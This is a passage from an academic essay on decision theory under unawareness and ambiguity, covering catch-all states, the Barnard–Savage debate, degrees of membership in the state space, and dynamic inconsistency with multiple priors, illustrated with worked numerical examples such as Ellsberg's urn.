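Of the people who read these numbers, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read the equivalent numbers of deaths. In Savage's theory the two versions describe the same acts, so nobody's preference should depend on which one she reads. For Blume and colleagues, "90 live" and "10 die" are different tests. A person treats them as equivalent only if their equivalence is part of her theory, the set of statements she takes for granted. The equivalence reduces the number of atoms these two tests give her from four to two, ruling out, for example, the one in which 90 patients live and it is false that 10 die.

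This explains the experiment, but it makes the standard of consistency easier to meet. A patient who chooses surgery after reading one leaflet and radiation after reading another can satisfy every axiom, because her mistake is in arithmetic and does not violate cancellation.

### What the derived probabilities mean

Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) explain in *Language-based Decisions* that if a person can compare all programs and satisfies the cancellation axiom, there is a number for each basic choice at each atom such that she ranks programs by the sum of their numbers. With Bradley's utilities and a probability of 0.5 for a bad report, the woman's numbers would be as follows.

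| | Bus | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| Bad report | −1 | −0.5 |
| Good report | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Taking the bus is worth −0.5, walking is worth −1, and following the report is worth −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

To get an expected utility, one has to split each of these numbers into a probability and a utility. Bjorndahl and Halpern begin this step of their proof by choosing any probabilities that are positive for every atom, since the utilities can be adjusted to compensate, as they can with the menus. She gets the probability of 0.5 back only if she adds that walking is equally bad whatever is reported.

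The theorem thus requires much less of a person than Savage's. It shows that she acts as if she had some probability, but many probabilities would represent her choices equally well, so she need not defend any particular one. For the same reason, she cannot use the derived probability to judge how likely a bad report is. Blume and colleagues also allow incomplete preferences, which they represent with sets of probabilities and utilities.

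### Acts that leave something open

Bjorndahl and Halpern go further and describe the effects of acts in words too. Their basic acts have the form do(φ), which means making the statement φ true. A policymaker can compare do(the minimum wage is $15) with do(true), which amounts to doing nothing. The first act is underspecified because it leaves open whether businesses will close or employers will replace workers with machines.

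The person fills in what the description of an action leaves out. Bjorndahl and Halpern borrow an idea from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who used it to interpret statements about what would have happened. In each state, do(φ) leads to the closest state in which φ is true, and the person's preferences reveal which state she considers closest. Suppose she is indifferent between "raise the wage" and "raise the wage, with job losses", but strictly prefers "raise the wage, without job losses". Then she takes it for granted that raising the wage would lead to job losses. Two policymakers with the same values and probabilities can still disagree about the policy because they consider different states closest.

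This is closer to how people talk about policies, but the proof requires many acts that no policymaker can perform. It assumes that a person can rank do(φ) for every complete description of the world and for every "either this description or that one". With ten basic statements, there are 1,024 complete descriptions and 523,776 such pairs. In one description, the minimum wage is $15, no jobs are lost and every other statement is true, and the person must treat bringing this about as an option. Bjorndahl and Halpern leave open whether one can relax the assumption.

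A more basic limitation is that someone has to supply the language. Blume and colleagues say they take the tests as given, just as Savage took the states as given. This is an improvement in one respect, since a person knows which words she uses but may never have thought about states. Twenty yes-or-no questions are also easier to write down than the roughly one million combinations of answers to them.

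But a program can't depend on a question the person can't put into words. Newton had no test for whether a photon was in two places at once, and the detective had none for whether the garden gate was unlocked until she thought to ask. Each new basic test can double the number of atoms, and the person then has to decide how to rank the programs that use it, because her old ranking covers only programs that don't.

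## Whether a catch-all state can complete the list

A person can cover the questions she has not thought of by adding a last entry, "something else", to her list of states. The list is then complete by definition, and Savage's theory seems to apply again. Barnard and Savage argued about this in the discussion after Savage's 1959 London lecture.

### The argument in London

Barnard's objection, as Savage and colleagues record it, concerned statistical hypotheses, which serve as the states when a statistician tries to explain her data. Their probabilities have to add up to one, so she has to list all of them. Barnard thought nobody could do this, because someone with more imagination or information could always propose an explanation later that nobody had considered. He preferred likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true,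 and likelihoods don't have to add up to any particular total.

Savage answered that one can always complete the list with a catch-all, "something else". A person has a probability for it as she does for any other hypothesis, and although this probability may be poorly defined, it is usually "definitely very small". In principle she also has probabilities for the data given "something else", though Savage conceded that these were likely to be particularly vague.

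Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. A list of every possible temperature would seem to cover all the answers, but californium might turn straight into vapour without melting, or it might behave like glass. Savage said that a chemist could still use Bayes' rule to get a probability for each temperature, on the condition that californium has a melting point. She needs only her prior for the melting point on that condition, and the probability of her thermometer reading given each possible melting point. She doesn't need to know how likely it is that there is no melting point, or what the thermometer would show in that case.

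Barnard replied by asking how likely a penny is to land heads, given "something else". Suppose a statistician gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that a penny is fair, 0.09 to the hypothesis that it lands heads three times in four, and 0.01 to something else. The penny then lands heads ten times in a row. The probability of this is about 0.001 if the penny is fair and 0.056 if it is biased. Let *L* be its probability given something else. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of something else is

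0.01*L* / (0.0059 + 0.01*L*),

where 0.0059 is the contribution of the two listed hypotheses.

| *L* | Fair | Biased | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.148 | 0.852 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.786 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.457 |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.318 | 0.627 |

In every row the biased penny is about 5.8 times as probable as the fair one. The statistician can compare the listed hypotheses, as Savage said, but she can't tell how probable either is until she has a value for *L*. Even if the catch-all has a small prior, its probability may not stay small.

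Savage could answer that she isn't free to choose any *L*. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and their probabilities given the catch-all must add up to one, so the catch-all can't fit all of them well. If she spreads these probabilities evenly, a particular sequence with five heads and five tails barely changes the catch-all's probability, leaving it at about 0.011. She has to choose *L* before the tosses, because afterwards anyone can invent a hypothesis on which exactly that sequence was certain, and setting *L* to 1 would raise the catch-all's probability to 0.92.

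Choosing *L* for ten heads in a row is harder, since an even spread seems wrong. She might choose a higher *L* because the penny could have two heads, but once she has thought of a two-headed penny, it belongs on the list as a separate state. The catch-all then contains only what she has not thought of, which gives her little basis for choosing *L*.

### Working without the catch-all

Lindley called Barnard's objection a red herring. In his view, a statistician's final probabilities cover only the hypotheses suggested so far and are conditional on there being no others. In the penny example, these are the 0.148 and 0.852 in the first row. If someone suggests a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, she adds it to the list.

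The statistician Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis would then have a prior of zero one day and a positive prior the next. Lindley replied that he had kept a probability of ε for other hypotheses all along. Barnard pointed out that ε might be anything up to 1, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance". Lindley said he did not care what value ε had as long as it was not 1.

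Lindley's reply to Bartlett requires the statistician to decide how much of ε belonged to the new hypothesis. Suppose someone suggests the two-headed penny only after the ten heads. If she gives it 0.008 of the original 0.01, its probability after the ten heads is about 0.57, and if she gives it 0.001, about 0.14. Both figures ignore what is left in the catch-all. The odds between the fair penny and the biased one stay the same, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But she has already seen the ten heads, so she can't easily say what share she would have given the two-headed penny before seeing them.

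Barnard also asked what such conditional probabilities are good for. Suppose a statistician concludes that one penny has a one-third probability of being fair, given one set of alternatives, and that a second penny has the same probability, given a different set. Barnard saw no reason for her to act the same way in both cases. Lindley answered that all probabilities are conditional, and that he would take bets at 2 to 1 on either penny. Barnard said this made sense only if Lindley knew that the condition was true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet.

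The probability of the catch-all affects how much a bet is worth. Suppose it ends up at 0.01 for the first penny and 0.6 for the second. A ticket that pays $99 if the penny is fair is then worth about $32.70 for the first and $13.20 for the second. If the seller refunds the price whenever the catch-all turns out to be true, both tickets are worth $33, as Lindley thought. But few choices can be reversed in this way. A patient who has taken a drug can't undo it if her illness turns out to be one the doctor had not considered.

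Barnard was wrong to say that likelihoods would give the same odds between two hypotheses as conditional probabilities do. The ten heads favour the biased penny by about 58 to 1, whereas the statistician's final odds are only 5.8 to 1, because she began by thinking the fair penny ten times as probable. Her prior therefore affects the odds between the two pennies even without the catch-all. But Barnard was right that only an unconditional probability gives the odds on a hypothesis against everything else, and she needs both ε and *L* to calculate it.

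### A catch-all also needs a utility

To choose between acts, a person has to know what each act would lead to in the catch-all state, as well as how likely that state is. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, thought someone with reason to expect the unexpected could do no better than add a final state labelled "none of the above", with "a very ill-defined consequence". Savage's acts assign a definite consequence to every state, so this one doesn't really fit his theory.

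Economists have debated a similar problem about contracts, most of which omit many things that might happen. They usually explain these omissions by the difficulty of foreseeing or describing such events. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this difficulty need not matter if the parties can forecast their payoffs. Suppose a firm orders a machine that nobody has designed yet. Neither side can describe the possible designs, but both expect one to be worth 100 to the buyer and cost the seller 40, and another to be worth 70 and cost 30. Their contract can specify the design worth 100, at a price of 70, and they can add the physical details once the designs exist. The contract also needs a procedure that gives both sides a reason to identify the right design honestly.

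The result holds if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, and in the usual models it holds even with renegotiation if they are slightly risk-averse. It also assumes that the best contract treats two states alike when they differ only in ways that don't affect the parties' preferences. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, responded with a model meant to give the idea of an incomplete contract a rigorous basis. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, still criticized this literature's foundations, although he valued its insights into who should own productive assets.

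Even if Maskin and Tirole are right, their result is little help with Machina's catch-all state. The firm and its supplier lack a description of the machine, but they know what the possible designs are worth and how likely each is. Someone who adds "none of the above" to her list usually doesn't know the value or likelihood of the possibilities it covers.

### A price for the unknown

Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, put the catch-all among the consequences instead of the states. In their example, a patient can take an old drug or a new one. Each drug may succeed, fail or do something that nobody has described. Building the states from acts and consequences, as before, gives nine states, only four of which are fully described.

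Suppose success has a utility of 10 and failure 0. The old drug has been in use for years, and the patient is sure that it holds no surprises. She gives it a 0.6 probability of success. For the new drug she gives success 0.7, failure 0.2 and an unforeseen effect 0.1. If *u* is the utility of the unforeseen effect, the old drug is worth 6 and the new one is worth

7 + 0.1*u*,

so she should take the new drug if *u* is above −10.

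Her choices can reveal *u*. Suppose someone promises her that if an unforeseen effect turns up, she can have either a plain failure or an even chance between a success and the new effect, whatever it is. If she is indifferent between the two, *u* must be −10. *u* is higher for someone who finds the unknown exciting and lower for someone who fears it.

Karni and Vierø allow such promises only in the five states where something unforeseen happens. In the other four, each drug simply succeeds or fails, so nobody could deliver an unforeseen effect. For the same reason, they don't simply add a catch-all consequence to Savage's theory. That theory would require the patient to rank an act that gives her the unforeseen effect in every state, including those where no such effect exists. Because its list of states is fixed, it also couldn't assign a probability to her discovering something new.

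The patient's choices can also show that she suspects her list is incomplete. If *u* is −20, the new drug is worth only 5 to her, and she takes the old one. But if someone offers her a prize for naming the drug that will succeed, she names the new one. If her list contained only success and failure, these choices would be inconsistent, because the drug more likely to succeed would also be the better one to take.

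New knowledge can make people feel more ignorant or less, so Karni and Vierø let the probability of further surprises fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery. Mapping the earth left fewer regions unknown, but finding the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had been able to ask before. Suppose doctors find that the new drug causes a rash, and the patient gives the rash a probability of 0.06. She might leave 0.04 for other unforeseen effects, or she might decide that nobody understands the drug and give them 0.2. The theory can describe either reaction, but it includes no rule for which one she should have.

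It also puts a single utility on everything unforeseen. A patient might fear the unknown effects of a drug much more than those of a change in diet, but *u* must be the same for both. An alternative by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, which Karni and Vierø summarize, distinguishes good surprises from bad ones, but it ranks every good surprise above all known consequences and every bad one below them. An act open to good surprises is then better than any act without surprises, which is hard to accept if the act without surprises has excellent known results.

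### Exploring for the sake of surprise

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) use a fixed value for the unforeseen to explain why people try things that look unpromising. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding cobras to collect it. The governor had not considered this, but he learns from the growing number of snakes that he had misunderstood the situation. In another, an invented tribe, the Aitions, prays before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. Since the sun always rises after they pray, they never learn that their belief is wrong.

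To let such people explore, Halpern and colleagues add two numbers. The value *v*\* is a person's guess at what it would be worth to learn something that overturns her beliefs, and ξ(*a*) is the chance that act *a* will lead to this. She values *a* at

ξ(*a*) · *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) · (the value of *a* if nothing surprising happens).

Suppose a day with prayer and sunshine is worth 9 to the Aitions, a dark day is worth 0, and each day counts nine tenths as much as the day before. Praying forever is then worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. If they skip one prayer and resume the next day, they expect one dark day followed by sunshine, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Now suppose they see a one-in-ten chance that skipping the prayer brings a surprise worth *v*\*, and would see no further chance of one after a dark day. Skipping is then worth 0.1*v*\* + 0.9 × 81, so they should try it only if *v*\* is above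 171. If the chance were one half, *v*\* would only have to exceed 99.

As Halpern and colleagues point out, exploring becomes attractive when the known options are poor. The model explains how hope for the unknown can affect a choice, but the Aitions cannot work out *v*\*. If they could learn only that they may stay in bed, and each prayer lowers their utility by 1, the discovery would be worth 10 a day, or 100 in total, but they could easily guess much more or much less.

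### Degrees of membership

These theories give the catch-all an ordinary probability. Dominitz and Manski (November 2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, do not. They think the usual theory distinguishes too sharply between listed and unlisted states, so they use a degree of membership from 0 to 1 instead, a term they take from fuzzy set theory. Each labelled state *s* has a degree μ(*s*), and the unlabelled residual state *r* has a degree μ(*r*).

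Degrees of membership need not add up to one. A planner choosing a climate policy might give six climate models degrees of 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If she comes to take the last one more seriously, she can raise its degree without lowering the others, whereas raising one probability requires lowering another. A degree of membership measures how firmly a state belongs on the list, while a probability measures how likely the state is to be true, assuming the list is right.

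Dominitz and Manski give an example from monetary policy of what can go wrong without a residual state. The economists Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent treated the US Federal Reserve as a Bayesian that had to choose among three theories of inflation. Their analysis begins in 1960, before economists had developed two of the theories, and they gave each of these a prior of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski object that both theories belonged in the residual state at that time.

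They propose three requirements for a decision rule that uses degrees of membership, initially assuming that the residual state has degree 0.

- If one act is at least as good as another in every state with positive membership, and better in some, the rule must not rank it lower.
- What happens in states with zero membership must make no difference.
- Suppose the rule picks an act that would be best if state *t* were true. If *t*'s membership rises and nothing else changes, the rule must still pick an act that would be best in *t*.

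One rule that meets all three is to multiply the value of an act in each state by the state's degree of membership, add up the products, and choose the act with the highest sum. With finitely many states, this is expected utility. Degrees of 1 and 0.3, for example, lead to the same choices as probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The degrees do make a difference in the second rule that meets all three, a weighted form of minimax regret, which multiplies the regret in each state by the state's degree of membership.

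Weighted maximin fails. It multiplies an act's value in each state by that state's membership, and judges the act by the lowest product. Suppose a farmer can plant wheat, worth 10 in a dry year and 3 in a wet one, or barley, worth 8 in a dry year and 5 in a wet one. Wet years have membership 1.

| Membership of dry years | Wheat, dry | Wheat, wet | Barley, dry | Barley, wet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
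| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | tie |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 5 | wheat |
| 0.8 | 8 | 3 | 6.4 | 5 | barley |

The first row violates the second requirement because the impossible dry year makes the two crops tie, although barley is better in the only year that can happen. From the second row to the third, the membership of dry years increases, but the farmer switches away from the crop that is best in dry years. This violates the third requirement.

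Dominitz and Manski illustrate the violation of the third requirement with an example in which all values are negative, but the example doesn't work. Raising a state's membership lowers a negative product, so the switch they describe can't happen. With only negative values, weighted maximin meets the third requirement, apart from ties. This suggests a better reason to reject the rule. The zero point of utility is arbitrary, so subtracting 20 from all four of the farmer's values should change nothing, but the rule then picks barley in the second row too. The other two rules depend only on differences between acts, so they don't have this problem.

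### Bounds instead of a guess

Dominitz and Manski then let the residual state have positive membership. They ask only for limits on how much better or worse one act could be than another in that state, not for the value of each act or a probability distribution over its possible values. They call the result "partially known unknowns".

In their medical illustration, a clinician has to choose between watching a tumour and removing it. Surgery has a value of 0.8 whether or not the tumour is malignant, and watching has a value of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that it is malignant. Watching is better if *p* is below 0.2. Suppose *p* could be 0.05, with membership 1, or 0.5, with membership 0.3.

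| *p* | Membership | Regret from watching | Regret from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Ordinary minimax regret favours surgery, because its greatest regret is 0.15, compared with 0.3 for watching. With the weights, the greatest regret from watching falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is less than 0.15, so the clinician should watch. The weighted sum also favours watching, by 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06.

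Now suppose the tumour might behave in a way that nobody has described. The clinician can't say what either option would then be worth, but she thinks surgery would be better by between 0.1 and 0.6. Her choice depends on which behaviours this catch-all state includes.

| Membership of the residual state | Weighted advantage of surgery there | Weighted sum | Weighted minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
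| 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.03 | watch | watch |
| 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.12 | no ranking | watch |
| 0.7 | 0.07 to 0.42 | surgery | surgery |

In the middle row, the 0.06 in favour of watching lies inside the range, so the weighted sum doesn't settle the choice. Weighted regret always settles it, and the clinician switches to surgery when 0.6 times the residual state's membership reaches 0.15, the greatest regret from surgery.

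Dominitz and Manski use bounds of this kind to interpret the precautionary principle, which favours safe options over those that could bring unpleasant surprises. In their interpretation, someone who follows the principle assumes that in the residual state the safe option is at least as good as the other and may be much better. They suggest that rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions may be the safe option in climate policy, because warming could exceed the forecasts of every existing model.

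The choice thus depends mostly on the bounds, and someone has to justify them. A clinician who worries about unforeseen complications of surgery would reverse the signs and keep watching, however large the residual state's membership. Using bounds is still better than making up a single utility, because she can see which assumption her choice depends on. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to put even one number on the residual state's membership, and they plan to find out whether they can.

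Dominitz and Manski's proposal also does not answer Barnard's question about the penny. To learn from data, a person who uses the weighted sum multiplies each state's membership by the probability of the data under that state. They explain this only for labelled states, and the probability of the data under the residual state is still unspecified.

### When most of the effects are unforeseen

Savage thought the catch-all workable if a person can tell herself in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. She can plausibly do this when the question is about a penny, but less plausibly when she wants to do the most good for everyone, now and in the distant future. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that someone with this aim can't conceive of many of the futures that matter to her choice, and can't trust her intuition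 to account for them precisely enough when she compares two strategies. DiGiovanni therefore replaces expected value with "unawareness-inclusive expected value", an imprecise quantity meant to cover the possibilities she has not thought of, and concludes that she should suspend judgment about which strategy is better.

In Dominitz and Manski's terms, she has very wide bounds on a residual state that she can't set aside. Suppose the effects she can foresee favour one charity over another by 100 units. If the unforeseen effects could shift the comparison by 1,000 units in either direction, she can't rank the two. She still couldn't rank them if the possible shift were half as large, since 500 is more than 100.

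*Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess* takes the other side, as its title indicates. A natural argument for that side mistakes a lack of evidence for evidence of balance. The argument is that she has no reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour either charity. If she treats them as equally likely to go either way, they cancel, and she can choose based on the 100 units alone. Someone who had never heard of cydophines would make the same mistake if they were sure that one half was the right probability.

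Impartiality may require only that a person give everyone's interests equal weight. She could do that and still compare the charities just by the effects she has some reason to expect. She would then have a reason to choose the first charity, though she could not say it would do more good overall.

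## Whether doing without a single probability is a mistake

A person who uses a set of priors can defend any one of her choices taken alone. Critics of sets of priors think problems arise when she makes more than one choice and learns things in between, as most people do.

### Changing her mind about the ball

Suppose a dealer draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow, and offers a woman a bet. If the ball is yellow, she gets $100. If it is not, the dealer tells her so, and she then bets on red or blue, winning $100 if she is right. She follows the maxmin rule and considers every mix of blue and yellow possible.

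Planning to bet on blue amounts to holding the Not red ticket, which is worth 66.7 to her. Planning to bet on red amounts to holding the Not blue ticket, which is worth 33.3. So she plans to bet on blue.

The dealer then says that the ball is not yellow, and she applies Bayes' rule to each of her priors. If a prior gives blue the probability *b*, its new probability for red is

(1/3) / (1/3 + *b*).

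This is 1 when *b* is 0 and 1/3 when *b* is 2/3. The new probability of blue therefore lies between 0 and 2/3.

| Bet if the ball is not yellow | Value before the draw | Value after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | **66.7** | 0 |
| Red | 33.3 | **33.3** |

She now prefers red and abandons her plan. Blue had looked safe because a shortage of blue balls would have meant plenty of yellow ones, and she would have won on those too. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, yellow balls can no longer make up for a shortage of blue. She would switch even with a smaller set of priors. If she considers only urns with 18 to 42 blue balls, the plan to bet on blue is worth 66.7 and the plan to bet on red 53.3, but after the news red is worth 41.7 and blue 37.5.

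Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. It cannot happen to someone with a single prior who uses Bayes' rule, because the rule divides her probabilities for red and blue by the same number. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts the usual Ellsberg choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

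### What the switch can cost

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier version of their article, works through the consequences. Suppose the woman can have a Not blue ticket for free or pay $1 for the dealer's bet. If she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, she pays the $1 because her plan to bet on blue is worth 65.7, but she then bets on red.

| | Red ball | Blue ball | Yellow ball |
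|---|---|---|---|
| Free Not blue ticket | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| What she ends up with | $99 | −$1 | $99 |

She has paid a dollar for something she could have had free.

If she does foresee the switch, she will pay to avoid information. By choosing blue before the draw, she gets the Not red ticket, worth $66.7. If she hears the news first, she will bet on red, which is worth $33.3 to her now. She would therefore give up as much as $33.3 to stop the dealer from telling her. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who refuses to look at free data should be embarrassed. They find the refusal especially odd here, since theorists introduced ambiguity to deal with a lack of information.

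She could also force herself to keep to her plan, but then money she has already spent affects her choice. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless she pays a fee in advance, which raises its prize to $100. If the fee is $30, paying it and planning to bet on blue is worth 36.7, more than the 33.3 she can get by keeping her money and betting on red. If the fee is $40, she keeps her money. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she faces the same two bets whether or not she paid, and the fee doesn't change what either bet pays. Yet she bets on blue if she paid and on red if she didn't.

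### News that widens the range

Information can also make a person's probabilities less precise. In the urn, the probability of red was exactly 1/3 before the dealer spoke and could be anything from 1/3 to 1 afterwards. If he had said "yellow", the probability would have been 0. In stranger cases, the range widens whatever the person learns. Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in 1993.

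Suppose a woman still has no idea whether all cydophines are abordites. A friend who heard the talk tosses a fair coin out of her sight and says only whether the coin "matches" the answer. Heads matches if all cydophines are abordites, and tails matches if they are not. Let *q* be the probability that they are. If her friend reports a match, the probability of heads is

½*q* / (½*q* + ½(1 − *q*)) = *q*,

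and if he reports no match, it is 1 − *q*. Since she allows *q* to be anything from 0 to 1, her probability for heads spreads from exactly one half to the whole range, whichever report she hears. Under the maxmin rule, a $100 ticket on heads falls in value from 50 to 0. She knows in advance that this will happen, and that after either report she would sell the ticket for a dollar.

The wider range is easier to defend than the sale. The report ties the coin to a question about which she knows nothing. After a match, someone whose *q* is 0.9 should raise her probability for heads to 0.9, and someone whose *q* is 0.1 should lower hers to 0.1. The woman has no grounds for choosing either value. The harm comes from how she uses the range, because she judges the ticket as if *q* were 0 after a match and as if *q* were 1 after a mismatch. No single value of *q* would make both reports lower the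 probability of heads.

### Foreseeing the switch

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theorist can have any two of three things: complete freedom in describing attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism, which means that after some news a person's choice depends only on what can still happen. A theorist can't have all three because dynamic consistency and consequentialism together amount to the sure-thing principle, which the usual Ellsberg choices violate.

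Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and has the person anticipate her later choices and pick the best plan that she will actually follow, an approach that the economist Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s. Suppose the dealer adds another option, to be chosen before the draw, that pays $50 if the ball is not yellow and still $100 if it is. The woman values this at 50. She would rather commit to betting on blue, which she values at 66.7, but she knows that she would end up betting on red, which she values at 33.3, so she takes the new option. She never ends up with something worse in every state than another option she had.

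On this view, she dislikes losing the power to bind herself, not information as such. Suppose she has to bet either on "red or yellow" or on blue. With no further information, she picks "red or yellow", worth 33.3. If the dealer will tell her whether the ball is yellow, and she can bind herself in advance, she can plan to bet on yellow when it is yellow and on blue when it is not. That plan is worth 66.7, so the information is worth 33.3. If she can't bind herself, she will bet on red when the ball is not yellow, and the information is worth nothing.

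In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2011) shows that one can observe this foresight without asking the woman what she expects to do. If she would pay to be bound to blue, but is indifferent between choosing later and being bound to red, she must expect to choose red. The method resembles the one Kreps and others used to infer future tastes from choices between menus.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away her cigarettes is fighting an urge she can't argue herself out of, whereas the woman at the urn made up her set of priors to help her think and can revise it. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study only the preferences a person keeps after reflection, and that criticism of those preferences expresses the critic's own taste. His answer refutes the charge that the woman contradicts herself, but it assumes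 that her preferences would survive reflection, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt.

### Choosing priors that fit the news

Epstein and Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002) keeps dynamic consistency and restricts the set of priors instead. Its condition, rectangularity, depends on what the person will learn. If she will learn whether the ball is yellow, she must be willing to combine any of her probabilities for yellow with any of her probabilities for red given that the ball is not yellow, even if they come from different priors.

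The urn doesn't satisfy this condition. In Epstein and Schneider's set of priors, the urn may hold 15 to 45 blue balls. An urn with fewer yellow balls has more blue ones, so a low probability of yellow goes with a low probability that a ball is red if it isn't yellow. To make the set rectangular, the woman has to add priors that break this link. In the smallest rectangular set that contains her original priors, the probability of red ranges from 0.2 to 0.556, although she knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red.

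| Ticket | Value with original set | Value with rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Blue | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Not red | **66.7** | 44.4 |
| Not blue | 50.0 | **50.0** |

She no longer changes her mind after the news, but only because she now plans to bet on red from the start. Epstein and Schneider admit that restoring consistency reverses the Ellsberg ranking. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings and natural in others. It is natural, for example, when a price moves up or down by one each day and the probability of moving up always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A person can be unsure about each day's step separately, so her set of probabilities is rectangular and she keeps to her plans.

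That covers many models in finance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover what a person should do with any information she gets, and that learning "not yellow" is not an unusual case.

### Keeping to the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep both dynamic consistency and the usual Ellsberg choices by giving up consequentialism. After the news, the woman applies Bayes' rule only to priors that leave her original plan optimal. If she planned to bet on blue, she can drop every prior with fewer than 15 blue balls. Bets on blue and on red are then both worth at least 33.3, so she has no reason to switch.

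If yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to bet on red, and she could have kept all her priors. Her beliefs after the same news therefore depend on a prize that she can no longer win. Hanany and Klibanoff show how large the difference can be, using an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. The person thinks there could be 30 to 50 red balls, and she can bet on black, bet on red, or take about 0.53 of the prize if the ball is either black or red. To keep to her plans after learning that the ball is not yellow, she must put the probability of black at 0.53 or more if yellow would have paid nothing, and at 0.47 or less if it would have paid the full prize.

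Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this distorting one's beliefs, and Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings. A defender can say that the woman chose blue for the sake of the whole plan, in which yellow protected her, and that she had already allowed for the ball not being yellow. That is a respectable reason to stick to the plan, but it gives her no reason to think that the urn contains more blue balls, so the theory is more convincing as an account of why people stick to their plans than of what they believe.

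Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses a related idea. It describes how AI agents can learn when their hypotheses cannot include the true environment because the world is too complex to model fully. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions (in a generalized sense), and the agent maximizes its worst-case expected utility. When it learns that an event has not happened, it keeps a record of what its policy would have earned under each distribution if the event had happened. If the woman at the urn kept such a record of the yellow prize, a bet on blue would still be worth 66.7 and a bet on red 33.3, so she would keep to her plan.

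In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories of ambiguity aversion do not make the Ellsberg choices rational. Nehring proposes aiming for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity, and accepting that such choices depend on the context and violate the usual consistency conditions. Minimax regret also violates one of those conditions, since under that rule adding a Yellow ticket changed the choice between Red and Blue.

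### A sure five dollars

The philosopher Adam Elga argues against imprecise probabilities with an example that involves no new information. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010), a person cares only about money, and her probability for rain is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers her two bets, one right after the other, and she knows in advance that both are coming.

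| | Rain | No rain | Expected gain at 0.1 | Expected gain at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | $5 | $5 |

She need not take both, since someone confident of rain would take only B. But if she refuses both, she is certain to end up $5 worse off than if she had accepted both, and Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that. Many rules for imprecise probabilities allow her to refuse both, because each bet looks bad under some of her probabilities.

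Elga then considers rules that forbid it. She could use the midpoint of her range, 0.45, which for simple bets is equivalent to using Binmore's equal weights. But if her evidence is too weak to support an exact probability, it seems too weak to support a price of exactly $45 for a $100 ticket on rain. She could narrow her range to fit what she has just done, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain, even though it is no evidence of rain. Or she could plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga objects that once she has refused A, B has the same consequences as if nobody had offered her A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

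Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the maxmin rule against this argument, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Working backwards shows this for a maxmin chooser with foresight. If she has accepted A, she will accept B, because it raises her worst expected result from −$5 to $5. If she has refused A, she will also refuse B and end up with nothing. She can foresee this, so she accepts A, then B, and gets $5. The argument therefore works only against a maxmin chooser who looks at each bet separately.

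### Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

Bewley's theory, in which a person prefers one act to another only if it is better under every prior, needs a different defence, since working backwards doesn't help her. If she has accepted A, she has no preference between adding B and stopping there, because B alone has a negative expected gain when the probability of rain is low. Her default is to keep what she has, so she would stop at A. She also has no preference between A alone and nothing, so by the same default she refuses A at the start, then refuses B, and misses the $5.

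Without the default, another sequence of offers can cost her money. Suppose she holds a dollar and the Red ticket from Ellsberg's urn, and considers every mix of blue and yellow possible.

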